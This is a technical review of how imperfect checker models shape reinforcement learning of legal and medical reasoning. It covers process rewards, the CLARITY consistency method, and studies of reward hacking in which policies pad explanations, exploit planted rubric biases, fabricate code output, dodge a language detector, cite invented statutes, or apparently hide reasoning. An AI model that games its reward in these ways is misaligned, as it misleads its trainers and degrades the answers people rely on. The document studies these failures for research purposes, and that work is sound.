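Lin and colleagues also gave the seven-billion-parameter model a much broader task, using it as a process reward model with the same instructions they would give a larger one. The policy earned its reward only for responses that this checker judged free of any possible error. The table compares policies trained this way with policies trained on answer-only reward.

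| Share of responses | Law, answer-only | Law, 7B process reward | Medicine, answer-only | Medicine, 7B process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and consistent | 45.0% | 42.0% | 57.8% | 60.2% |
| Consistent | 69.3% | 68.2% | 81.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct | 58.5% | 54.7% | 63.6% | 60.8% |

On the combined measure, the process reward model did worse than answer-only reward in law and slightly better in medicine. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, which alone could produce a difference of about three points with the roughly 2,100 validation questions in law and about four points with the 1,272 in medicine.

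The 15-point rise in consistency in medicine is far too large to be due to chance. Nearly all the correct medical answers came with consistent reasoning, but fewer answers were correct. Training with the checker seems to have reduced the medical policy's contradictions without improving its medical knowledge. When Lin and colleagues removed the answer options and trained with the same checker, the share of correct and consistent responses fell from 28.5% to 26.1% in law and from 42.5% to 39.8% in medicine.

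The study attributes the checker's failure to both limited expertise and inadequate capacity, but did not test them separately. The legal results suggest that missing knowledge is not the whole explanation. Contradictions were as common with the process reward as without it, even though noticing them takes no knowledge of law and the same model detected 94% of them in the narrower test. Perhaps its verdicts on the law were so erratic, or so uniform, that its ability to catch contradictions had little effect on the reward. The difference between the legal and medical results is also hard to interpret because the legal questions were in Chinese and the medical ones in English.

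Running the quiz and the repeat on this checker would be inexpensive. The main limit would be knowledge if supplying the relevant articles made its legal verdicts accurate, and capacity if it still accepted reasoning that misapplied the rules.

### What reward models respond to

Another way to diagnose a checker is to remove or alter parts of its input and see how its scores change. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* with four reward models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, that score solutions to mathematics problems.

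In the truncation tests, the team removed the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. Removing the question changed the scores least, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. In other tests, the team shuffled the questions, pairing solutions with the wrong ones, or replaced the numbers in a question with random numbers. Both changes affected the scores more than removing the question. Replacing the numbers had the largest effect, especially on grade-school problems.

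The team then tested whether these changes affected the reward model's choices. In best-of-16 selection, a policy writes sixteen solutions to each problem and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Without selection, the policy averaged 64.4% across four mathematics benchmarks.

| What the reward model saw | Average with the 1.5B reward model | Average with the 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
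| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| First half of the solution removed | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| Second half of the solution removed | 64.6% | 64.5% |
| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4% | 64.7% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and rely little on understanding the problem. Their most striking evidence is that removing the question lowered the smaller model's result only from 66.5% to 66.1%. But selection had gained only 2.1 points, so leaving out the question removed about a fifth of the benefit. The loss in points was larger when there was more to gain. With a weaker policy that averaged 24.8%, an eight-billion-parameter outcome reward model raised the average to 35.2% by choosing among eight solutions, but only to 32.2% without the question.

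The question's small effect also need not indicate a flaw in the reward models. A mathematical solution usually restates the numbers it uses, so a reader can often work out the question. The reward models did use the question when they had one. Giving them the wrong question removed nearly all the benefit of selection for the seven-billion-parameter model and, with the weaker policy, pushed the average slightly below the level without selection.

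These results show that the reward models favour complete solutions that fit the question. No test compared a valid solution with a matched one that was equally coherent but false, so the results don't show whether the models can distinguish the two. The tests also used mathematical problems, so they reveal little about missing domain knowledge, and they didn't include larger reward models. A developer could still use the method to test a legal checker by replacing the facts of the dispute with those of another case. If the checker's verdicts barely change, it isn't checking whether the law fits the facts.

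### Expert-annotated flaws in several fields

Building matched sets from scratch is expensive, so a developer can start with an existing collection. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides long solutions that experts have either confirmed as correct or annotated with specific errors. It covers medical exam questions, surgery, US contract and evidence law, graduate-level science, mathematical theorems, Python programming and Lojban, an artificial language with a grammar based on logic.

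In the medical exam set, models made all the errors unprompted. For the science questions, experts wrote the flawed solutions. In the other sets, models inserted errors on request and people reviewed the results. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), an earlier and longer version of the paper, explains that in the law, surgery and Lojban sets, where every sentence has a label, a sentence was included only if two experts independently agreed.

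Recchia and colleagues asked models to judge whether a solution was correct and, if it was flawed, to find the error that experts had found. Performance on one task didn't always predict performance on the other. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at judging correctness, but worse at identifying the error. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, which may have favoured some styles of explanation.

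The two error rates can differ widely even for a human expert. According to the longer version, a clinician who judged the medical solutions passed 56% of the flawed ones but rejected only 8% of the correct ones. The clinician identified the specific error in 34% of the flawed solutions, compared with 80% for the best model. The labels came from several clinicians, so a panel would probably have done better than one person.

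Models that did well in one field didn't reliably do well in another. The small reasoning model o3-mini did well on science and programming but very poorly at identifying legal errors. It may have been a capable reasoner that lacked legal knowledge. However, GPT-4o, which is not a small model, also did very poorly on law, and the law set contains only 40 solutions. The cause remains uncertain without a quiz on the legal rules involved.

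Newer models have closed some of the gaps. In the 2025 version, every model did much worse than human experts on Lojban. The 2026 version added o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, and o3 roughly matched the experts. o3 was also the strongest model overall on the medical, science and programming sets.

The science set includes a comparison that comes close to repeating the test with the facts supplied. Working alone, the best model found the first error in 69.1% of flawed solutions. When o3 also saw a correct solution, with both solutions labelled, it found the first error in 78.5%. The 95% ranges overlap slightly, at 62–76% and 73–84%, but the higher score suggests that models miss some errors because they don't know the right solution. However, this comparison can't separate knowledge from capacity, because a correct solution supplies the reasoning along with the facts. Some of the remaining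 21.5% may reflect disagreement about which error came first.

The hardest task in the collection is the closest to catching a plausible shortcut. In one part of the programming set, models read arguments that reached the right verdict about a piece of code for the wrong reasons, and had to explain what was wrong with the argument. The best model succeeded on 40% of these arguments, compared with 77% on a related set of flawed arguments about code. Human programmers matched the reference explanation only 26% of the time, so the labels probably account for some of the difficulty. But Recchia and colleagues reviewed common failures and found that both models and annotators often missed subtle errors in arguments with correct verdicts. Answer-only reward reinforces legal and medical rationales that reach the right answer for the wrong reasons, so a developer who tests a checker mainly on rationales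 with wrong answers is likely to overestimate how many shortcuts it will catch.

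## Working out what training does with the checker's errors

Matched pairs show how often a checker errs, but not what a policy will learn from the errors. Random errors mostly slow learning. But if the errors depend on something the policy can change, such as the length of a rationale or the presence of a citation, the policy can learn to adjust that feature to get a higher reward.

Gupta and Joshi describe how random errors weaken the reward. Suppose a checker accepts 20% of bad responses and rejects 10% of good ones, regardless of their content. The average reward is then 0.9 for good responses and 0.2 for bad ones, so the policy gets 70% of the signal that a perfect checker would give. This difference of 0.7 is the gap in acceptance rates that the total variation distance limits. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that a policy learns when the gap is positive, drifts when it is zero and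 gets worse when it is negative. Coding experiments support this prediction, but the type of error also matters. At a gap of 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

A checker's errors on expert reasoning are probably systematic. A checker without knowledge of the Contract Law will tend to pass any invented article of that law that looks plausible, and the policy determines how often such articles appear.

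### One group of six answers

Suppose a policy answers a legal question six times during GRPO training. Two answers are correct and have detailed, sound rationales. Two are correct but discuss each option in only one sentence, much like the shorter reasoning Lin and colleagues got when they left out their method's preparatory stage. The last two are wrong. The checker rejects both wrong answers and one of the detailed correct ones.

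| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the checker made no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, accepted | 1 | +1 | +0.71 |
| Detailed, falsely rejected | 0 | −1 | +0.71 |
| Short (two answers) | 1 each | +1 each | +0.71 each |
| Wrong (two answers) | 0 each | −1 each | −1.41 each |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. The detailed answers therefore have an average advantage of 0, while the short ones have +1. Without the false rejection, both styles would have the same advantage.

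One such group changes the policy very little. The effect builds up only if the checker rejects detailed rationales more often than short ones, which it might do because each added step is another chance for a wrong objection. If a checker wrongly objects to 3% of sound steps, independently, and rejects a rationale after any objection, it will reject about 9% of sound three-step rationales and 31% of sound twelve-step ones. A policy can avoid many of these rejections by writing fewer steps.

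False acceptances can also favour shallow reasoning. Suppose the two short rationales are plausible shortcuts. A checker that caught them would reward only the two detailed answers, giving each an advantage of +1.41 and each shortcut −0.71. A checker that accepts all four gives each +0.71, which rewards the shortcuts instead of penalising them and halves the advantage of sound reasoning. If the checker also rejects one of the detailed answers, the advantages are those in the table, and training favours the shortcuts over the detailed answers.

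### How far a shortcut can spread

Many developers limit how far training can move a policy by subtracting from the reward a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They usually measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. With this penalty, one can work out where training would end if it found the best trade-off between reward and drift.

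Treat the policy as choosing between sound attempts and shortcuts. Let *p₀* be the starting share of shortcuts, *p* their share after training, and *β* the weight of the penalty. The policy maximises

p × R(shortcut) + (1 − p) × R(sound) − β × [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

where each R is the average reward for that kind of rationale. Let the gap be R(shortcut) − R(sound). At the maximum the derivative with respect to *p* is zero, which gives

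gap = β × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))]

and therefore

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp(gap/β)

Training multiplies the odds of a shortcut by exp(gap/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result for individual responses, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that the maximum is unique.

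Suppose 5% of rationales are shortcuts at the start, odds of 1 to 19. With a gap of 0.2 and a penalty weight of 0.05, training multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55, and shortcuts reach about 74%. With a gap of 0.1 they reach 28%. With no gap they stay at 5%, even if the checker never catches one. The penalty weight matters as much as the gap. At a weight of 0.02, a gap of 0.2 takes shortcuts to 99.9%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that with a small enough weight, any advantage in reward outweighs the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

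An undetected shortcut therefore spreads only if it earns more reward on average than a sound attempt. Suppose a response earns 1 when its answer is right and the checker passes its rationale, and suppose the checker passes every rationale. On easy questions, sound attempts might reach the right answer 90% of the time, and a shortcut such as matching keywords to a familiar article 60% of the time. The shortcut then earns 0.3 less on average, and it almost disappears during training. On hard questions, sound attempts might succeed 30% of the time and the shortcut 50%. The shortcut then earns 0.2 more on average, and most responses come to use it.

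False rejections can create a gap in reward even when shortcuts and sound reasoning are equally accurate. If each gives the right answer 60% of the time, but the checker passes 95% of shortcuts and only 70% of sound rationales, the average reward is 0.57 for shortcuts and 0.42 for sound rationales. With a penalty weight of 0.05, training then raises the share of shortcuts from 5% to 51%. This is again most likely on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker without reference answers that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter. The same checker rejected 68% of wrong responses from the weakest models but only 17% from the strongest, so a gap measured before training may widen as the policy improves.

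In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that shortcuts were concentrated on hard problems. They gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that separated eastbound from westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which satisfied a checker that compared only the resulting labels. The researchers exposed these lists by renaming the trains, since only a real rule still works with the new names. Across all the models, they found 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. They then trained two copies of one model, and shortcuts became more common only in the copy whose checker didn't rename the trains.

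*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a case in which undetected errors didn't spread. Small coding models were trained against test suites that accepted some wrong programs. The reward for wrong programs stayed flat throughout training, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on new problems fell very little. Each gap in the tests was specific to one task, so the policy had no general habit to learn from it.

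The formula leaves out some features of actual training. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1. This at least doubles the reward gap before the penalty applies, so the shortcuts that would have reached 74% would exceed 99%. A shortcut could also spread by chance, even if it earned no more than sound reasoning. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward by itself pushes a policy towards a narrow range of outcomes, and that the drift penalty only opposes this pressure.

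### Planted errors in arithmetic

The formula also assumes that the policy tries shortcuts often enough to learn from them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) tested how much this matters by training models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals. Software could compute every true answer, so the researchers could plant specific errors in the checker and still measure real accuracy.

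In two of their tests, the checker passed any response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with an accurate checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". "Certainly" did little harm in itself, because the model could open with it and then do the sum. But once nearly every response contained the word, they all earned the same reward and learning stalled. When the word was "python", the model wrote code that it couldn't run and then made up the output.

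Egashira and colleagues summarise this difference with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage an accurate checker would have given the responses that contain the pattern. Common patterns with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage became rarer, even though the checker always rewarded them. The odds formula would have predicted growth, since a guaranteed reward exceeds what an honest attempt earns on average. But the model wrote these patterns so rarely that it mostly learned from accurate rewards for other responses.

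The checker's overall error rate was a poor guide to the trained model's accuracy. When the checker accepted wrong answers close to the true one on either side, the model's accuracy plateaued. When it accepted them on only one side, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the model ended up less accurate. The one-sided tolerance probably taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

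Planted false rejections mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both could then keep improving at arithmetic. False rejections may do more harm in law and medicine. Changing the language of a sum doesn't affect whether it is correct, but a policy that avoids rejection by leaving out legal detail may leave out the reasoning that its answer depends on.

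### Training against an exact measure of reasoning

Egashira and colleagues could measure only whether answers were right. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where software can also score the reasons exactly. The task uses access rules, which determine whether a software agent's request should go ahead. Ten features describe each request, including the user's role, the authentication level and whether the message contains credentials. Only 124,416 combinations are possible, so the software can test every one. For any decision, it lists every minimal set of features that is enough to determine that decision, whatever the values of the other features.

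The policy receives a request, the rules and the decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision. Software extracts the features that the explanation cites and calculates two numbers. Precision (P) is the share of cited features that belong to at least one of the smallest sets. Recall (R) is the largest share of any one set that the explanation covers. The true score combines them, minus penalties for excessive length or a misstated decision:

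score = 2PR / (P + R)

One explanation cited eight features, three of which mattered. It had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.375, so its true score was 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven faulty checkers and trained a four-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. The exact scorer graded every response but did not affect training. The model began with a true score of 0.731 on 96 unseen cases, and training with the exact reward raised this to 0.871, averaged over two runs. In the table, damage is 0.871 minus the true score after training with the faulty checker, averaged where there were two runs. The fourth column shows how often the checker preferred the worse of two explanations before training, with ties counting as half.

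| Checker | Fault | Average bias | Prefers the worse | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features if the cited ones settle the decision | Generous | 21% | 0.218 |
| Recall-only | Ignores precision | Generous | 19% | 0.179 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only the stated decision | Generous | 45% | 0.158 |
| Noisy | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | Harsh | 19% | 0.208 |
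| Coarse | Confuses related features | Generous | 4% | 0.046 |
| Outdated | Lacks one of the rules | Harsh | 7% | 0.014 |
| Language-model judge | A language model extracts the cited features | Harsh | 9% | 0.006 |

The policy exploited the sufficiency and recall-only checkers by padding its explanations. In the two sufficiency runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. The eight-feature explanation with a true score of 0.55 got a perfect score from the sufficiency checker. The policy's true score fell below its starting level while its reward was close to the maximum, so the policy had become worse at giving reasons.

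The odds formula helps explain why padding spread. The policy was often imprecise, and the sufficiency checker reduced its reward for leaving out a necessary feature but not for adding an irrelevant one. Citing nearly everything therefore earned more reward on average, even though a precise explanation could also get full marks. A legal checker that rewarded the right citation without penalising irrelevant ones would create the same incentive.

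The outcome-only checker, by contrast, gave every response in the group the same reward on 137 of the 150 steps, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from. The policy's true score went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change small enough to be chance. Nearly all of the 0.158 shortfall therefore came from improvement the policy missed rather than from a drop in its score.

The noisy checker did about as much damage as the sufficiency checker, but it didn't teach the policy to pad. The noise was severe, since misreading each of ten features 15% of the time corrupts about 80% of readings. Arunkumar and colleagues still conclude that generous errors are worse, because they did more damage relative to how often the checker misranked explanations. They estimate damage by multiplying the misranking rate by the share of steps with any learning signal and by a constant, which is 1.81 for generous checkers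 and 0.77 for harsh ones. For the first sufficiency run, the estimate is 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the measured damage was 0.204.

Those constants came from the same runs they describe, and they didn't hold up in new ones. The team rewrote the training program and tried eight more configurations, using two models of roughly four billion parameters. For one sufficiency run, the estimated damage was 0.311 and the actual damage was 0.084. The sufficiency checker did damage in all ten new runs, but only between 0.017 and 0.096, and the team could not explain why the original figure was so much larger. Generous errors again did more damage per unit of misranking, by a factor of 3.2, but the uncertainty ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the result is better supported than its size.

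In one of the new configurations, the policy's skill seemed to determine whether it exploited the checker. With longer preparatory training, damage to the smaller model rose from 0.017, which was indistinguishable from zero, to 0.087, so a stronger policy can be more at risk from the same checker.

The padding also carried over to real access rules that the model had not seen. It cited nearly every relevant feature, with a recall of 0.965, but tied for the lowest precision of the six models compared. The combined score hid this problem. The model scored highest because the real decisions depended on few features and the score favoured citing many.

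These experiments test only part of the odds formula. The training settings list no drift penalty, so nothing held padding at an intermediate level, and the results show only what the policy was moving towards after 150 steps. The evidence is mixed for the prediction that nothing changes without a gap. In the new configurations, damage was 0.019 and 0.094 in two outcome-only runs that differed only in random seed, although the reward was close to its maximum. Arunkumar and colleagues take this as a sign that a policy can drift where its checker has nothing to measure.

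The team had informally expected the policy to exploit the language-model judge, so the result surprised them. The judge only listed the features an explanation cited, and software did the scoring. Because the judge needed no knowledge of the rules and this was a single run, the result is no evidence that a judge could safely decide whether a legal rule is true.

### Planted biases in a rubric judge

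Checkers for open-ended answers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one question. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL to study how policies exploit these checkers. A 27-billion-parameter model scores each response from 0 to 1 against the question's rubric. A second copy of the model looks for one irrelevant feature and adds 0.5 if it finds it. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the two scores separately.

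They trained a four-billion-parameter model with GRPO on health questions and on instruction-following tasks, planting one of four biases in each run. They counted hacking as starting at the step when the bonus for the biased feature had clearly pulled the total reward away from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations of task and bias.

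| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A rigid structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Blessing phrases | Not exploited | – |
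| Health | A rigid structure | Not exploited | – |

The odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps, is the odds that a good response has the feature divided by the odds that a poor response has it. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in poor responses. Hacking began much later for self-praise, which had the lowest ratios. This fits the idea of a reward gap, because when a feature accompanies poor work, a lower rubric score offsets some of its bonus. But the pattern rests on six runs, which do not follow it exactly.

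Exploitation reduced the quality of the answers. On the health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. With the self-praise bonus, it scored 36.1. With the bonuses for words and blessing phrases, it scored 44.4 and 43.2, keeping only part of the improvement.

The size of the bonus had less effect on how quickly the model picked up shortcuts than the odds formula might suggest. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made word hacking on health questions start at step 70 instead of step 133. The start of the rigid structure moved only from step 316 to step 262, and at every bonus size the structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses. This structure was hard for the model to write. When asked for it directly, the model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The formula describes where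 training should end, but doesn't account for how hard a shortcut is to produce.

The mismatch with the formula is clearer for the two biases that the model didn't exploit. Suppose a feature appears in one response in a thousand and adds 0.5 to the reward. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the formula predicts that the feature will reach 96% of responses. But with eight responses to a question, the feature would appear in fewer than 1% of groups, so the policy would rarely get the chance to learn that it raises the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues think both features were too rare for the model to discover in the time available, and that longer training might change the result.

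An invented legal rule is unlikely to have that protection. The untrained model in Lin and colleagues' study already attributed false content to Article 167, and a false citation is about as easy to write as a true one. If such citations receive even slightly more reward than honest attempts on hard questions, training can therefore make them a habit.

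## Asking a mid-sized checker only about consistency

If a mid-sized checker can't tell a real article from an invented one, a developer can limit it to checking whether a rationale is consistent with its answer. CLARITY, the training method that Lin and colleagues propose, uses a seven-billion-parameter checker only to identify the options endorsed in a rationale, and software compares those options with the answer. The same model performed poorly as a full process reward model, but this narrower task requires little more than ordinary reading comprehension.

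### From rationale to reward

The policy puts its rationale and its answer inside separate tags, so software can split them. The checker, an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, receives the exam question and the rationale but not the answer. Its prompt presents the rationale as a student's work and includes three worked examples. The checker must identify which answer the student believes is correct, and it replies with letters such as "ABD". The policy loses a point if those letters differ from its answer, or if the checker can't find clear verdicts in the rationale.

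The penalty for unclear verdicts stops the policy from avoiding contradictions by being vague, but it also favours rationales that are easy to read. CLARITY therefore trains in two stages. Stage 1 uses 500 questions and rewards the policy for discussing the options one by one, whether or not its answer is right. The algorithm checks this with a pattern match for each option's letter in the rationale. Stage 2 uses the remaining questions, drops this reward, and adds rewards for a correct answer and for consistency.

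| Stage | What the reward depends on | If met | If not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct tags | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | Option-by-option structure | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | Correct tags | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | Answer exactly matches the key | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | Rationale endorses the same options as the answer | 0 | −1 |

An appendix to the paper describes stage 1 differently from the algorithm, with a reward for the answer and none for structure. The algorithm is more reliable here, because the main text matches it and the list of weights includes a structure reward.

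In stage 2, a right answer with a consistent rationale earns 1 and a wrong answer with an inconsistent one earns −1. The two mixed cases both earn 0. CLARITY samples six answers to each question, so one group might look like this:

| Answer | Advantage with answer-only reward | CLARITY reward | CLARITY advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, consistent (two answers) | +0.71 each | 1 each | +1.21 each |
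| Right, inconsistent (two answers) | +0.71 each | 0 each | −0.24 each |
| Wrong, consistent | −1.41 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Wrong, inconsistent | −1.41 | −1 | −1.70 |

CLARITY mildly discourages right answers with contradictory rationales, which answer-only reward reinforces. As a side effect, it can reinforce the reasoning behind wrong answers to hard questions. If all six answers are wrong, answer-only reward gives the policy no training signal, but CLARITY still scores consistent answers above inconsistent ones. If three of the six are consistent, each of those three gets an advantage of +1.

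*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving a consistency bonus only to right answers. It trains models on questions about videos and uses no separate checker. Instead, a slowly updated copy of the policy assigns a probability to the policy's answer, given the question and the rationale. A right answer earns the bonus if that probability is close to or above the average for the right answers in the group.

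CLARITY also changes the questions. DeepSeek-V3 turns each option into a free-standing statement, and software regroups statements from different questions under a stem such as "Which of the following statements are wrong?" These new questions, in which the policy can no longer work out one option from another, replace the easiest half of the originals from step 100 of stage 2. DeepSeek-V3 is a large model, so Lin and colleagues' description of CLARITY as needing only a small general-purpose model applies only to the reward. The rewriting made a modest difference. In a test without the consistency checker, the share of correct and consistent answers fell from 54.9% to 53.6% when they instead joined each question to its options mechanically.

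### Fewer contradictions, the same accuracy

The table averages the results for law and medicine.

| Training | Correct and consistent | Consistent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 90.5% | 39.4% |
| Answer-only reward | 51.4% | 75.3% | 61.1% |
| Answer-only reward, regrouped questions | 55.1% | 82.2% | 61.1% |
| Two stages with checker, original questions | 56.0% | 91.6% | 59.3% |
| Full CLARITY | 58.9% | 91.8% | 61.3% |

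Full CLARITY raised the share of answers that were both correct and consistent by 7.5 points over answer-only reward. Final accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, though the abstract of the published version, by Lin and colleagues, calls the 7.5 points a gain in final accuracy. The gain came almost entirely from better reasoning behind the right answers, about 96% of which had a consistent rationale after CLARITY, compared with about 84% after answer-only training.

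The untrained model was already consistent 90.5% of the time, so CLARITY mostly prevents the loss of consistency that answer-only training causes. The checker accounts for most of this effect, but regrouping the questions without a checker also raised consistency by nearly seven points, perhaps because harder questions leave less room for guessing. When the checker was used without regrouping, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, which is small enough to be chance.

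On 2,114 legal validation questions, right answers with contradictory rationales fell from 285 after answer-only training to 42 after CLARITY, but wrong answers with consistent rationales rose from 513 to 840. Consistency became a weaker sign of a right answer, with 65% of consistent responses correct after answer-only training and 58% after CLARITY. A lawyer who used contradictions as a warning would get far fewer warnings from the CLARITY model, though it is wrong about as often.

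Lin and colleagues also regrouped the legal validation questions in the same way as the training questions. On this harder test, 14.6% of responses were correct and consistent after answer-only training and 23.7% after training with the checker on the original questions. Consistency rose from 55.4% to 90.2%, but the share of consistent responses that were correct stayed at about 26%. This is roughly what one would expect if the checker removed contradictions without changing the policy's knowledge of law. After training on regrouped questions, about 30% of consistent responses were correct, with or without the checker.

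### Leaving out stage 1 or weakening the checker

When Lin and colleagues removed stage 1, responses became much shorter, and more of them assessed the options together instead of one at a time. A language-model judge rated these responses well below those from the full method. The likely cause is that the checker misreads complicated rationales more often than simple ones, so simple ones get a higher reward on average. Lin and colleagues suspect that the policy may even have hidden complex reasoning to avoid penalties.

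Length doesn't explain every error, though. On the question about the infected knee, the model trained without stage 1 wrote a long answer but still diagnosed a staphylococcal skin infection instead of gonorrhoea.

With stage 1 in place, responses that treated the options as a whole became rarer at first, increased again in stage 2, and then levelled off. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy learned to save detailed analysis for questions that need it. It could also be a weaker version of the same drift towards brevity, and we can't tell which from the levelling-off alone.

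A checker with 1.5 billion parameters also made the policy's responses more superficial. It had missed most contradictions in Lin and colleagues' detection test, so even this narrow task seems to require a minimum model size, somewhere between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

Lin and colleagues then replaced the checker with pattern-matching software. Answer accuracy fell by 11.4%, and performance on other kinds of task hardly improved. The policy learned to write short responses in the fixed format that the software recognised. For the policy to keep writing freely, the checker has to recognise the many different ways it can reject an option. *OS-Oracle* (2025), which trains models to judge actions in graphical interfaces, uses a consistency reward that combines rules with a model.

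Adding the checker model lengthened training from about eight hours to at least a day on eight A800 graphics processors. Lin and colleagues suggest that a much smaller text classifier could replace it, but training one would require a large collection of rationales labelled with the option each supports.

### Can small models guide experts?

Lin and colleagues conclude that small general-purpose models can guide the training of expert models. To test whether the reasoning had improved in more than consistency, they recruited one expert in each field who had passed the professional examination. Each expert scored responses to 50 validation questions on a scale of 1 to 5.

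| Criterion | Law, answer-only | Law, CLARITY | Medicine, answer-only | Medicine, CLARITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Professionalism | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Readability | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

The "correctness" score measured whether the reasoning was logically sound and consistent with itself, with little weight on factual precision. The "professionalism" score measured whether the response used accurate domain knowledge and whether that knowledge contributed to the reasoning. Professionalism is therefore the relevant score for plausible shortcuts, and it rose by 0.2 points in law and 0.3 in medicine.

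These are small gains for a sample of this size. If scores typically vary by about one point between responses, the difference between two separate averages of 50 scores each has a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 points. The margin would be narrower if the expert scored both models on the same questions and tended to score them alike. Each field had only one expert, so the results can't show how much of the gain reflects that person's taste. The comparison was with full CLARITY, so the regrouped questions, rather than the checker, may have produced the improvement. In law, the score after training was still below the middle of the scale.

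Other results suggest that the checker contributed little expertise. Lin and colleagues tested the models on open-ended legal and medical tasks, scoring each answer by how much wording it shared with a reference. The policy trained with the checker on the original questions scored 23.6 in law and 18.3 in medicine, below the answer-only policy's 26.6 and 19.4. Full CLARITY scored 27.2 and 22.6. By this crude measure of quality, rewarding consistency alone did not improve the answers.

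The CLARITY model was both correct and consistent more often than GPT-4o on the Chinese legal questions (54.4% against 39.5%), but much less often on the medical questions (63.3% against 83.0%).

The claim holds in a limited sense. A small checker can keep a policy's reasoning readable while the policy learns the subject from the answer key. Answer-only training had already raised accuracy from 39.4% to 61.1%, and adding the checker's guidance did not change it.

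### Why consistency might improve substance, and why it can't guarantee it

There is good reason to expect some improvement in substance, because requiring the rationale to agree with the final letters means the key constrains the verdicts inside the rationale as well as the letters. On the question about the burnt equipment, a policy can no longer earn full marks by arguing that nobody owes the price and then selecting the option in which the buyer owes it. It has to argue that the price is still due, and practice at defending true conclusions may strengthen some true reasons for them. However, the policy earns the same reward if it defends the conclusion by citing an invented Article 147.

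Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the optimistic argument more formally in *CARE*. Their method for training medical models hides the question and has the policy infer the diagnosis from the rationale alone. A response earns reward only if its answer is correct, the diagnosis inferred from its rationale matches that answer, and the response is neither too predictable nor too surprising under the policy. They argue that this keeps shortcuts from influencing training, because a shortcut's answer depends on clues in the question and can't be recovered without them.

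Zhou and colleagues define shortcuts as rationales that are logically insufficient to reach the answer, and the argument works for those. But a rationale based on a false rule can be logically sufficient. If Article 147 did entitle the seller to the full price, option C would follow, so a reader who saw only the rationale would choose C.

A rationale can also pass the check by stating its answer at the end. CLARITY prompts the checker to identify the answer the student selected, so a closing line such as "the correct options are A and C" could be enough, whatever came before it. The CLARITY model's legal rationale ends with just the letters "AC". This can't explain the whole improvement if DeepSeek-V3, which measured consistency after training, used more than the last line, but nobody has measured how often the checker itself used more than that line.

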